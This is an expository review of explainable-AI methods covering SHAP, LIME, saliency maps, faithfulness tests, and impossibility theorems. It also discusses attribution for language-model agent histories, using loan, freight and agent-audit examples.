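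Maier and colleagues want to test explanation methods on a complex system whose workings are completely known. They rebuilt the Atari console as software that gradients can flow through, and its memory and screen exactly matched those of a reference version on all 64 games. So far they have shown only that gradient explanations of the console are feasible. Understanding the console is also not enough to explain how a network trained to play on it chooses its actions.

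Counterfactual explanations show a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) cites controlled studies in which such explanations improved people's understanding of an agent, but notes that researchers have applied them only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Long histories and language-model agents

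An agent built on a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a booking system, and reading the results. Its input at each step can include the developer's instructions, the user's messages, stored memories, tool results and its own earlier actions. Whether or not the agent learned by trial and error, its actions affect its later inputs, so explaining one action means searching a long history.

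Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, replay the history one step at a time and measure how much each step raises the log-probability of the action the agent eventually took:

gainᵢ = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

Qian and colleagues then remove sentences from the steps with the largest gains. In one case, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had saved money and brought in extra income. The researchers demonstrated the method on eight cases they had constructed themselves.

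The gains add up to the whole change in log-probability, as in a Shapley calculation that uses only the chronological order. If two steps contain the same decisive fact, the earlier one gets all the credit, whereas leave-one-out would give both zero.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, compared replay and removal on about 1,350 agent runs with a labelled main cause for each action. The table shows how often each method ranked that cause first when it came immediately before the action and when other steps came in between.

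| Action | Removal, immediately before | Removal, steps between | Replay, immediately before | Replay, steps between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 100% | 12% | 100% | 47% |
| Unsafe action | 85% | 37% | 41% | 30% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 95% | 45% | 18% | 13% |

The scores of 100% come from very easy cases, in which the only candidates were usually the system instructions and the user's request. In every row, both methods did worse when other steps intervened. Removal probably did worse because later steps repeat information from the original cause. Replay did better than removal on ordinary tasks, but worse on unsafe actions and refusals. The labels are also open to dispute, because a language model helped to produce them and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations.

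An action may have no single main cause, because it can involve several decisions. Suppose a customer-service agent cancels a flight. The airline's policy explains why it was allowed to cancel, and the user's first message explains which reservation number it entered. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) therefore make the auditor's question part of the input. Their method uses small open models to compare the actual action with an alternative that omits the part the auditor asks about, such as the reservation number. It then ranks the steps in the history using gradients and each passage's similarity to the question.

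Each small model needs two forward passes and one backward pass, while methods that remove or add text need about 41 to 64 forward passes. On 1,041 questions about the actions of agents running GPT-4.1, a combination of three small models identified the labelled source 64.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues also asked large models to read the history and answer directly, and the best of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was correct 60.4% of the time.

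The method never queries the model that took the action, so it can be used on agents whose developers keep the parameters private. In a separate test with open models, some of the stand-ins found the labelled sources better than the acting model's own gradients did. The labels mark where the information appears in the visible history, and Liu and colleagues state that such a trace doesn't establish what happened inside the model. An auditor who needs to know whether the agent relied on the airline's policy would have to change the policy text and run the agent again.

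## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

An explanation can look convincing and still be wrong about the model. Suppose a heat map for a photograph of a bird highlights the sky. Either the model relied on the sky, or it relied on the bird and the explanation method failed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues point out in *Unifying VXAI* (2026) that people can't reliably tell these cases apart by looking at the map. A map that highlights the bird is just as ambiguous, because a faulty method can highlight the bird even when the model relied on the sky.

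The field has no standard procedure for checking explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on automatic tests and sorted the tests into 41 groups. A practitioner can start by checking the arithmetic, which takes little time, and then move on to tests that alter the input or require training a new model.

### Check the arithmetic

If a method is meant to satisfy completeness, the first check is whether its attributions add up to the required total. With Integrated Gradients, a gap usually means that more steps are needed. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP always produce the right total, even when the individual attributions are wrong.

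The total can also reveal that explanations came from different models. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compares SHAP values from separate runs that were supposed to explain the same neural network. In each run, the baseline output plus the attributions should equal the model's output, a probability between 0 and 1. On one credit dataset, these sums differed between runs by as much as 0.22, so the runs had not explained the same output. For tree-based models, the sums differed only by rounding error.

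An analyst can check individual attributions by running the attribution software on a model whose exact values are known. Balfaqih and Arief (2026) did this with their own version of KernelSHAP in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*. They used a logistic regression model, for which a formula gives the exact SHAP values of the log-odds, and their results differed from those values by less than 0.000005. This is a good test for programming errors, but a linear model is the easiest case because KernelSHAP's linear fit can match it perfectly. Sampling error may be much larger for a neural network with strong interactions.

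### Run the explanation again

Explanation methods that use random sampling can give a different answer each time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measured how often this happens on four datasets. For each person, the researchers ran SHAP five times on the same model and input, with different random seeds. Each run filled in absent features from 100 reference cases. The table shows how often two runs produced different sets of top three features, comparing all ten pairs of runs. It covers KernelSHAP with randomly drawn reference cases and FT-Transformer, a neural network that had the highest disagreement rates of the five kinds of model tested.

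| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs with different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

Even the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, but in only 4.4% on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes.

In one German Credit case, the model gave an applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. In one of the five explanation runs, the top three reasons were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. No feature made the top three in more than three runs. The explanations for this applicant were unusually inconsistent. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features made the top three in at least four runs.

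Rankings change easily when attributions are close together. For the refused applicant, the median attributions of savings and checking account status were 0.055 and 0.050, so a small sampling error could reverse their order. This is also why the explanations seemed stable when measured by the straight-line distance between two sets of attributions, which almost never exceeded the level the researchers had calculated for random variation. An analyst who reports only that distance would miss changes in ranking, which an applicant is most likely to notice.

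Using more reference cases makes the top three inputs more consistent. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the number from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of differing top threes from 49% to 19%. K-means instead replaces the random sample with a small set of representative cases. This made repeated runs much more alike, but in 78–90% of comparisons their top three differed from the one calculated with all the training data, because the representative cases had changed the baseline. For a decision tree, the figure was 89% with K-means and 6% with random samples.

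Explaining a model's outputs for 9,000 applicants in the Give Me Some Credit dataset once took about 24 hours, or roughly ten seconds each, so five runs for one applicant would take less than a minute. A lender could report the median and range of each feature's attribution across those runs, and how often the feature ranked in the top three.

Running an explanation method again can't reveal an error that is the same every time. Occlusion with a fixed baseline uses no sampling, so it gives identical results on every run, but it still counts the loan applicant's joint penalty twice.

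### Randomise the model

Replacing a network's learned parameters with random numbers destroys what it has learned, so an explanation that depends on that learning should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests heat maps this way. The researchers randomised a network's layers one after another, starting with the layer nearest the output, and drew a new map at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images.

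Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Randomising the parameters left the maps from these two methods almost unchanged. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after they had randomised many layers. But the signs of the attributions changed almost immediately, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero. The shape remains visible because both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so even random gradients produce a digit-shaped map for a white digit on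 a black background.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method can fail this test without being at fault. If a picture contains only a digit, a random network may respond to the digit too, so similar maps may be correct for both the random and the trained network. They made pictures containing two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the right answer. With Guided Backpropagation and with plain gradients, the random network's maps highlighted both objects, while the trained network's maps highlighted only the relevant one. Since both methods now passed, Yona and Greenfeld suggest that the test may be too weak to choose between them.

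How the parameters are randomised also matters, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). The paper suggests that randomising a network can make its output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map may therefore change partly because of this noise.

A map that doesn't depend on a model's parameters can't help find faults in the model, so the test is worth running on images with several objects. Passing it is a low standard, because a method that reversed every sign, so that high debt appeared to have raised the loan applicant's score, would also give different answers for different parameters.

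### Remove the features that supposedly mattered

If the model relied on a feature, removing that feature should usually change the output. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, introduced two measures based on this idea. Let s be the model's score for the output being explained, x the input, and R the features that the explanation names:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

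sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the output depended on the named features. Low sufficiency means that those features were enough to produce most of it.

For the loan applicant, let s be the number of points she lost relative to the reference applicant, so that s(x) = 30. An explanation that names a single reason then gets these results:

| Reason named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
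|---|---|---|
| High debt | 30 − 5 = 25 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Low income | 30 − 10 = 20 | 30 − 5 = 25 |
| Postcode | 30 − 30 = 0 | 30 − 0 = 30 |

Debt is the best single reason on both measures. Naming income and debt together would give perfect results of 30 and 0, but so would naming every entry on the form. The measures are therefore useful only for comparing explanations of the same length.

Deletion and insertion tests apply the same idea to a whole ranking of features. A deletion test removes features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the output after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order. In both tests, a good ranking changes the output quickly.

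Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict when features duplicate each other. For example, a lender might deduct a total of 30 points whether an applicant has low income, high debt or both. For an applicant with both, an explanation that names only debt has a perfect sufficiency score of 0 but the worst possible comprehensiveness score, also 0.

Balfaqih and Arief ran a deletion test on models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies will travel by air rather than by truck or ship. They trained six models on records of 5,964 shipments with 47 features. For each model, they removed the five highest-ranked features and compared the effect with that of removing five at random. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability of air transport, in percentage points.

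| Features removed | Replaced by the average | Replaced by a random shipment's value |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 | 17.9 |
| Five at random | 4.7 | 5.9 |

Replacing SHAP's top five features with average values also reversed 22.5% of the predictions, compared with 5.2% for random features. This is good evidence that both methods find features the models use. But random features are a weak baseline here, because most of the 47 features hardly affect any of the models. The test also uses only the order of the features, so it can't confirm the sizes or signs of the attributions.

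Balfaqih and Arief used two kinds of replacement because 43 of the features are yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the shipment is going to Nigeria. About one shipment in eight goes there, so the average value is about 0.13, which no real shipment can have. Drawing the value from another shipment keeps each indicator at 0 or 1, but can create a shipment with two destination countries. They suggest choosing replacements that are consistent with the other features.

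A developer can also exploit these unusual inputs to get better test results. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) does this by making a text classifier behave differently when words are removed from its input. On one dataset, comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 for explanations based on attention weights and from 0.05 to 0.65 for explanations that picked words at random, while the classifier's accuracy score stayed at 58.2. A high score on a removal test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation matches the model if the developer had a reason to optimise for the test.

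Remove and retrain, or ROAR, deals with unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on them. The tester removes the highest-ranked features from every example, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) notes that retraining is impractical in some settings. The result also describes the new model rather than the original. If postcode always matches income, a lender that removes income and retrains will lose no accuracy, because the new model can use postcode instead. ROAR would then suggest that income was unimportant, even if the original model used nothing else.

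### Plant a known answer

A tester can also create data for which they know the right explanation in advance. Yona and Greenfeld's pictures with two objects are an example, since a model can do well on them only by using the relevant object. In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the addition, and both reached 99% accuracy. The same picture therefore had a different correct heat map for each network. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the right object for both networks.

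The weakness of this test is that the model may not have learned the rule planted in the data. The network for the espresso and baboon pictures was right only about 77% of the time. When it was wrong, it may have been relying on the baboon, in which case a map highlighting the baboon would have been correct.

If features are correlated, even a highly accurate network may not use the same inputs as the original formula. Suppose the formula calculates loan scores from income but not postcode, and the tester uses applicants whose postcode always matches their income. A network could learn to use postcode and still predict every score perfectly. An attribution to postcode would then be correct for the network, but the tester would mark it wrong. Generating income and postcode independently prevents this. The tester can also skip training and apply the explanation method to the formula itself,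 as if it were an opaque model.

Artificial data generated from a known formula are best for testing whether a method credits irrelevant features or misses relevant ones. They are less useful for testing how much credit each feature gets, because even a known formula doesn't determine how to divide a penalty that several features cause together. A method that succeeds on a simple artificial task may still fail on a more complicated model.

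### When explanation methods disagree

Many practitioners run several methods and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always did this and 21 said they had often found that the explanations disagreed. To judge disagreement, the data scientists compared which features ranked highest, what order they came in, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. All but one thought that attribution values from different methods were not directly comparable. By their standards, occlusion and Shapley values agree about the loan applicant, because both methods rank debt first and count both problems against her.

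Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. How much the methods disagreed varied widely with the data.

- **Criminal records, 7 features:** for a neural network that predicted risk scores for defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.
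- **News articles:** the researchers compared the 11 most important words in each explanation. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the words appeared in both lists at the same position.
- **Photographs:** LIME and KernelSHAP shared about 95% of their top image regions. Between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, the rank correlation was 0.001.

Some of these methods measure different things, so disagreement doesn't always mean one of them is wrong. Balfaqih and Arief explained why their models predicted air transport for a shipment of 7,301 units to Nigeria. For most of the models, SHAP values showed that the quantity had raised the prediction, while LIME gave the quantity a negative coefficient. SHAP compares the actual quantity with the quantities in other shipments, while LIME estimates the effect of a small change. Suppose a model's score is 2 for a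 typical quantity, rises to 6 for a larger one and falls to 5 by 7,301 units. The quantity has added 3 compared with a typical shipment, but a slightly larger order would lower the score.

Agreement between methods can also mislead. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently agreed on the criminal records, but both can miss features whose effect has levelled off. Agreement is better evidence when the methods work in different ways.

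In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When KernelSHAP was one of the two, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. When asked how they settled such conflicts in their own work, 86% described improvised rules or were unsure. Faithfulness tests offer another way to decide, but they can also give conflicting results.

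### When the tests disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares tests on tabular data, notes that having so many to choose from leaves users unsure how to proceed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Two of them are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The third, infidelity, treats the attributions as predictions of how the score will change:

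infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The predicted change is the sum of the attributions of the removed features, and lower infidelity is better.

Their example has four features, all present in the input. The model's score is 20, and it falls by 12, 3, 2 or 1 if feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 is removed on its own. With only two features present, the scores are:

| Features present | Score |
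|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

The test uses three criteria to compare three explanations of the same output. Infidelity uses all four attributions and removes one feature at a time. The other two use only the two features with the highest attributions.

| Explanation | Attributions for features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
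|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three. Explanation B names features 2 and 3, which alone produce a score of 7, so it has the best sufficiency, 20 − 7 = 13. Explanation C names features 3 and 4. Removing them leaves only features 1 and 2 and a score of 1, so C has the best comprehensiveness, 20 − 1 = 19. Each explanation is best on a different criterion, even though all the calculations are correct.

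Shanklin and colleagues constructed this case to prove that such reversals are possible, so it doesn't show how common they are. They argue that a faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but a list of attributions doesn't specify a claim. It might mean that the output depended on the top features, that those features were enough to produce it, or that each number predicts the effect of changing its feature. A tester has to decide which claim to test, which altered inputs are relevant to it, and how to combine the results.

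In the loan example, each method's infidelity depends on which inputs the tester removes. If the tester removes only income or only debt, occlusion predicts the change exactly and has an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values are off by 7.5 points, for an infidelity of 7.5² = 56.25. If the tester removes both together, the Shapley values correctly predict a change of 30 points and have an infidelity of 0, while occlusion predicts 45, for an infidelity of 15² = 225.

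Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the use of an explanation has to justify the choice of test. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to refused applicants, where the legal rules and the purpose of the notice settle some of the choices and leave others open. For the loan applicant, the choice might look like this:

| What the reader will take the explanation to mean | Suitable test |
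|---|---|
| "Correcting this entry would raise my score by this much." | Change that entry alone and compare the scores |
| "These numbers account for the whole 30 points." | Completeness |
| "The model depended on these entries." | Comprehensiveness |
| "These entries were enough to get me refused." | Sufficiency, with the decision as the output |

Once an explanation's claim is fixed, it can be false, so faithfulness isn't a matter of taste. For example, telling the applicant that a higher income alone would get her approved would be wrong, because she would score only 50. Choosing the test before seeing the results also prevents a developer from running several tests and reporting the most flattering result.

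### Explanations designed to mislead

A provider can also build a model whose explanations look harmless. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows that this works because both methods query the model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data. The model applies one rule to inputs that look real and another to inputs that look artificial. A lender could discriminate against real applicants while the explanation, which relies mainly on artificial inputs, attributes the lender's decisions to a harmless feature.

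Most of the usual tests would fail to detect this. The attributions can add up correctly and stay the same on every run. A deletion test may even support the false explanation if it uses the same kind of artificial input. The Shapley values may be exact for the chosen value function, which includes the model's behaviour on inputs that no applicant would submit.

An auditor is more likely to see the model's real rule by testing it with realistic inputs. If the auditor changes only the suspect entry on a genuine form, and the result is still plausible, the model should apply that rule. A change in the score would then contradict an explanation that gave the entry no importance. The auditor can also compare real applicants who are alike except for the suspect feature, or measure refusal rates across groups. These comparisons don't depend on the explanation method, but a difference in refusal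 rates alone wouldn't prove that the model uses the feature, because the groups may differ in other ways.

The auditor also needs to know that the model under test is the one making the decisions. They could resubmit past applicants' forms and compare the scores with those on record. This would reveal many substitutions, but two models could give the same scores on those forms and different scores on others. With access to the model's code and parameters, the auditor could search more thoroughly for a second rule.

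A provider can mislead people without tampering with the model, for example by running SHAP with several seeds or baselines and publishing only the explanation that leaves out an embarrassing feature. An auditor can make this harder by fixing the method, baseline and number of runs in advance, then repeating the calculation independently.

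## What an attribution cannot reveal about the model

Even an attribution computed without error can mislead someone who uses it to predict how the model would treat a slightly different input. Several theorems demonstrate this problem for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and some also cover gradients and counterfactual explanations.

### Two models with one feature

If a model f has a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness allows only one attribution, f(1) − f(0), so SHAP and Integrated Gradients must give the same result.

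Suppose f(x) = 10x(x − 1), the baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1. The output is 0 at both points, so the feature's attribution is 0. But the output is sensitive to the feature at the input, where the slope is 10. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 1.1.

Suppose the output rises linearly from 0 to 10 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls linearly, reaching 6 at 1. The attribution at 1 is +6. Someone who raised the feature to 1.1 because the attribution is positive would lower the output from 6 to 4.

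Both attributions are correct. They compare the output at 1 with the output at 0, and that difference doesn't depend on whether the output is rising or falling at 1.

### No better than guessing in the worst case

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this result for every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would give it alone. The theorem concerns what such methods, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't reveal. *The Attribution Impossibility* mistakenly describes the theorem as a proof that no method can have both properties.

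Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly around its current value. The user sees only the attribution and has to choose an answer. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the output rises, and sensitivity is the probability of a correct answer when it falls. Each is the worst case over all the models the user considers possible. The theorem is

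specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No rule for interpreting the attribution can guarantee a better total than tossing a coin, which achieves 0.5 + 0.5, or always answering "falls", which achieves 0 + 1.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and that some of the baseline's values lie outside that range. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in either way near the input and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption. Linear models don't, and for them an attribution does reveal how the output responds.

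Two models are enough to show why the theorem holds. As the input increases from 0.9 to 1.1, one model's output rises from 4 to 8 and the other's falls from 8 to 4, so both give 6 at the input of 1. A straight line connects each to an output of 0 at the baseline, so both get an attribution of +6. A user who sees only "+6" has to treat the two models alike, so any rule that helps with one does equal harm with the other. Changing the falling model's baseline output to 6 or 12, without altering the model near the input, would change its attribution to 0 or −6. Any behaviour near the input can therefore occur with any attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

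The theorem doesn't cover the loan formula because its features are only 0 or 1. But Shapley values have a similar weakness there, since two lenders' formulas could produce identical values for the applicant even if low income alone lowered the score at one lender and raised it at the other. The proof covers the marginal version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but haven't proved it.

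### Do trained models behave this badly?

A worst-case theorem proves only that some possible model would mislead the user, and that model may not be the lender's. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider an average over very simple models, such as the family f(x) = ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline averages over the values 0.8 and −0.8. The attribution is then 0.36a − 1 and the slope at the input is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which is the case for about 31% of the models.

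They then trained ten neural networks in the usual way on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three collections of small images. For each network, they computed attributions for 20 inputs. They moved each tested feature's value up and down by as much as 10% of its range, and recorded which direction raised the output and whether the output varied unusually much. Finally, they tried to predict both results from the attributions.

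SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, as expected for questions about small changes. On images, every method was close to random guessing. The image results are weaker evidence about heat maps in practice, because the test treated single pixels as features, while people usually want to know about whole regions.

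These results don't contradict SHAP's good performance in the deletion test on freight shipments. That test replaced a feature with an average or randomly drawn value, which is close to the comparison SHAP makes. The experiments here tested small changes, whose effects SHAP doesn't measure.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model until the answer is clear. For example, someone who wants to know whether raising a feature raises the output can raise the feature and check the output.

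The number of queries needed depends on how fast the output can change. Suppose the feature and the output both run from 0 to 1, and the output never changes by more than the feature does. An analyst wants to know whether increasing the feature by up to 0.05 can ever move the output by 0.01. If some increase does, every feature value less than 0.01 away from that point must also give an output different from the original. At least one of five queries spaced 0.01 apart across the range will therefore show a change.

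The number of queries needed grows quickly when features can change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a change of this size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) applies direct querying to lending. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of feasible changes to that feature alone that would turn a refusal into an approval. Suppose an applicant has three loans, and the model would approve her with two loans or none but not with one. The score for the number of loans is 2/3. Age scores 0 because she can't change it. For the applicant with low income and high debt, debt scores 1 and income scores 0, although their Shapley values of −17.5 and −12.5 look fairly similar.

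Cheon and colleagues compared these scores with lists of the four features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest. The table shows results for refused applicants under logistic regression models. The second column is the share of applicants whom no change to a single feature could help, so no list could have a lower failure rate.

| Dataset | No single change helps | SHAP list has no helpful feature | LIME list has no helpful feature | SHAP list, changeable features only |
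|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans | 59.0% | 77.3% | 92.7% | 70.3% |
| German Credit | 25.8% | 100% | 91.7% | 65.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 27.6% | 46.8% | 65.5% | 33.1% |

Leaving out features that people can't change, such as age, helped a great deal on the German Credit dataset, where only 9 of the 36 features are changeable. Even then, many lists contained no helpful feature.

The study also includes a real case in which the model's output rises and falls as one input changes. An applicant who was using 99% of their available credit was refused. The model would have approved them at 66%, refused them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. The applicant could have followed correct advice to use less credit and still been refused a second time.

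Responsiveness scores also have limits. They require someone to specify which changes are feasible, cover only changes to one feature at a time, and don't divide a total among features. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes judging any explanation by how much it can improve performance on a decision task, which someone must also specify first.

### What an explanation adds to the output

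Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that what a reader already knows affects whether an explanation rules out any model behaviour that the output left open.

Let F be the set of models the reader considers possible. After seeing the output for an input x₀, the reader can keep only the models in F that give that output. Call this set F_predict. After seeing the explanation too, the reader can keep only those that would also have the same explanation, F_explain. Now draw a random sample S of other inputs. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is a positive probability that

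F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S

An explanation is informative about a model's outputs on a given set of inputs if it rules out at least one pattern of outputs that was possible before. It is uninformative if, with probability 1, every pattern that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

An explanation can be faithful to the model without being informative. For example, "Your score is 30 because the model's output is 30" is true, but it doesn't rule out any account of how the model produced that score.

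Suppose a model has an output of 6 and a gradient of −20 at an input of 1. If a reader knows that the model is a straight line, the gradient is very informative, because the output at 0.5 must be 16. If the line may have tiny wiggles, the gradient at 1 might belong to a wiggle, so it rules out nothing about the outputs on a sample of other inputs.

The table summarises the main theorems. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below $30,000 and debt above $20,000", together with its precision, which is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision.

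| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP, marginal | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision between 0 and 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
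| Anchor with precision of 1 | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees with a known maximum depth; functions with a known limit on their rate of change, if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

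The result for SHAP holds even for models that add up one tree per feature, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. If those trees can have any number of thresholds, someone who knows that a $20,000 debt lowered an applicant's score by 17 points cannot infer anything about the effect of a $19,000 debt.

Background knowledge can make the same explanation useful. If the slope is −20 when the feature equals 1, and can't change by more than 100 per unit of the feature, it must stay negative until at least 1.2. Raising the feature to 1.1 must lower the output by between 1.5 and 2.5. Knowing only a limit on the size of the slope would not be enough, because the slope could become positive just beyond 1.

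Similarly, suppose a counterfactual explanation gives an altered loan form that scores 55, where the lender approves scores of 52 or more. If the score can't change by more than 1 point per $1,000 of debt, the lender will also approve any form that differs from the altered one only in debt, and by no more than $3,000. Explanation cards are one way to give readers this missing information. The closest counterfactual is informative even without a limit on how fast the score can change, because every input closer to the original gets the original decision. But search programs usually can't guarantee that they have found the closest one.

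Günther and colleagues prove that the uninformative cases stay uninformative for any finite number of explanations, provided that any anchors don't overlap. A sufficiently flexible model can match each explanation by adjusting its behaviour in a tiny region and do anything elsewhere.

These theorems are consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that the gradient reveals whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. How small the changes must be depends on the model, and a reader who knows only that the model is differentiable can't tell whether a particular change is small enough.

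The definition counts an explanation as informative even if it restricts the outputs only in a minute region, so the right-hand column doesn't guarantee that a reader will learn anything useful. The negative results also concern only what an explanation rules out with certainty. A reader who thinks wildly irregular models are unlikely may reasonably learn something from an explanation that rules out nothing, but Günther and colleagues leave that kind of probabilistic argument to future work. Their theorems cover tabular data, not images or language models.

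### Ranking features that can replace each other

Retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse the importance of two correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking can then have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a feature has a larger attribution than another in a model, it ranks higher for that model.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
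- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a total.

The premise is that training can produce two models that order the same pair of features in opposite ways. Suppose income matters more than debt-to-income ratio in the first model and less in the second. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say income. A stable ranking must then keep income first for both models. But a faithful ranking must put debt-to-income ratio first for the second model, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful for both.

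This argument depends almost entirely on its premise, so in practice it matters how often models disagree. The paper found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In its experiments on artificial data, pairs of trained models ranked two features of equal effect in opposite orders about 50% of the time, as expected by chance.

| Correlation between features | Equal effects | Effects differ by 0.2 | Effects differ by 0.5 | Effects differ by 1 |
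|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

Correlation alone therefore doesn't make a ranking unreliable if one feature has a clearly larger effect. The exact thresholds are uncertain, because at a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the table shows 48% reversals but another experiment in the same paper found none.

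The theorem concerns a feature's overall importance in a model. The paper argues that explanations of single cases are at least as unstable on average, if differences between models are roughly independent of differences between cases. *Signal or noise?* found such instability in networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data with different seeds were all accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52.

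The proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and report a tie when two features are interchangeable. This helps a researcher who wants to know what models of this kind generally learn from the data, but not the loan applicant, whose refusal came from one model. If that model relied on income, averaging in others that never scored her form would make the explanation of her refusal less accurate.

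### Exploration and debugging

Günther and colleagues think uninformative explanations may do little harm when people are exploring data or debugging a model, because they can treat the explanations as hints. With the horse photographs, the heat map only raised a suspicion about the source tag. Editing the pictures confirmed it, and the theorems don't weaken that evidence.

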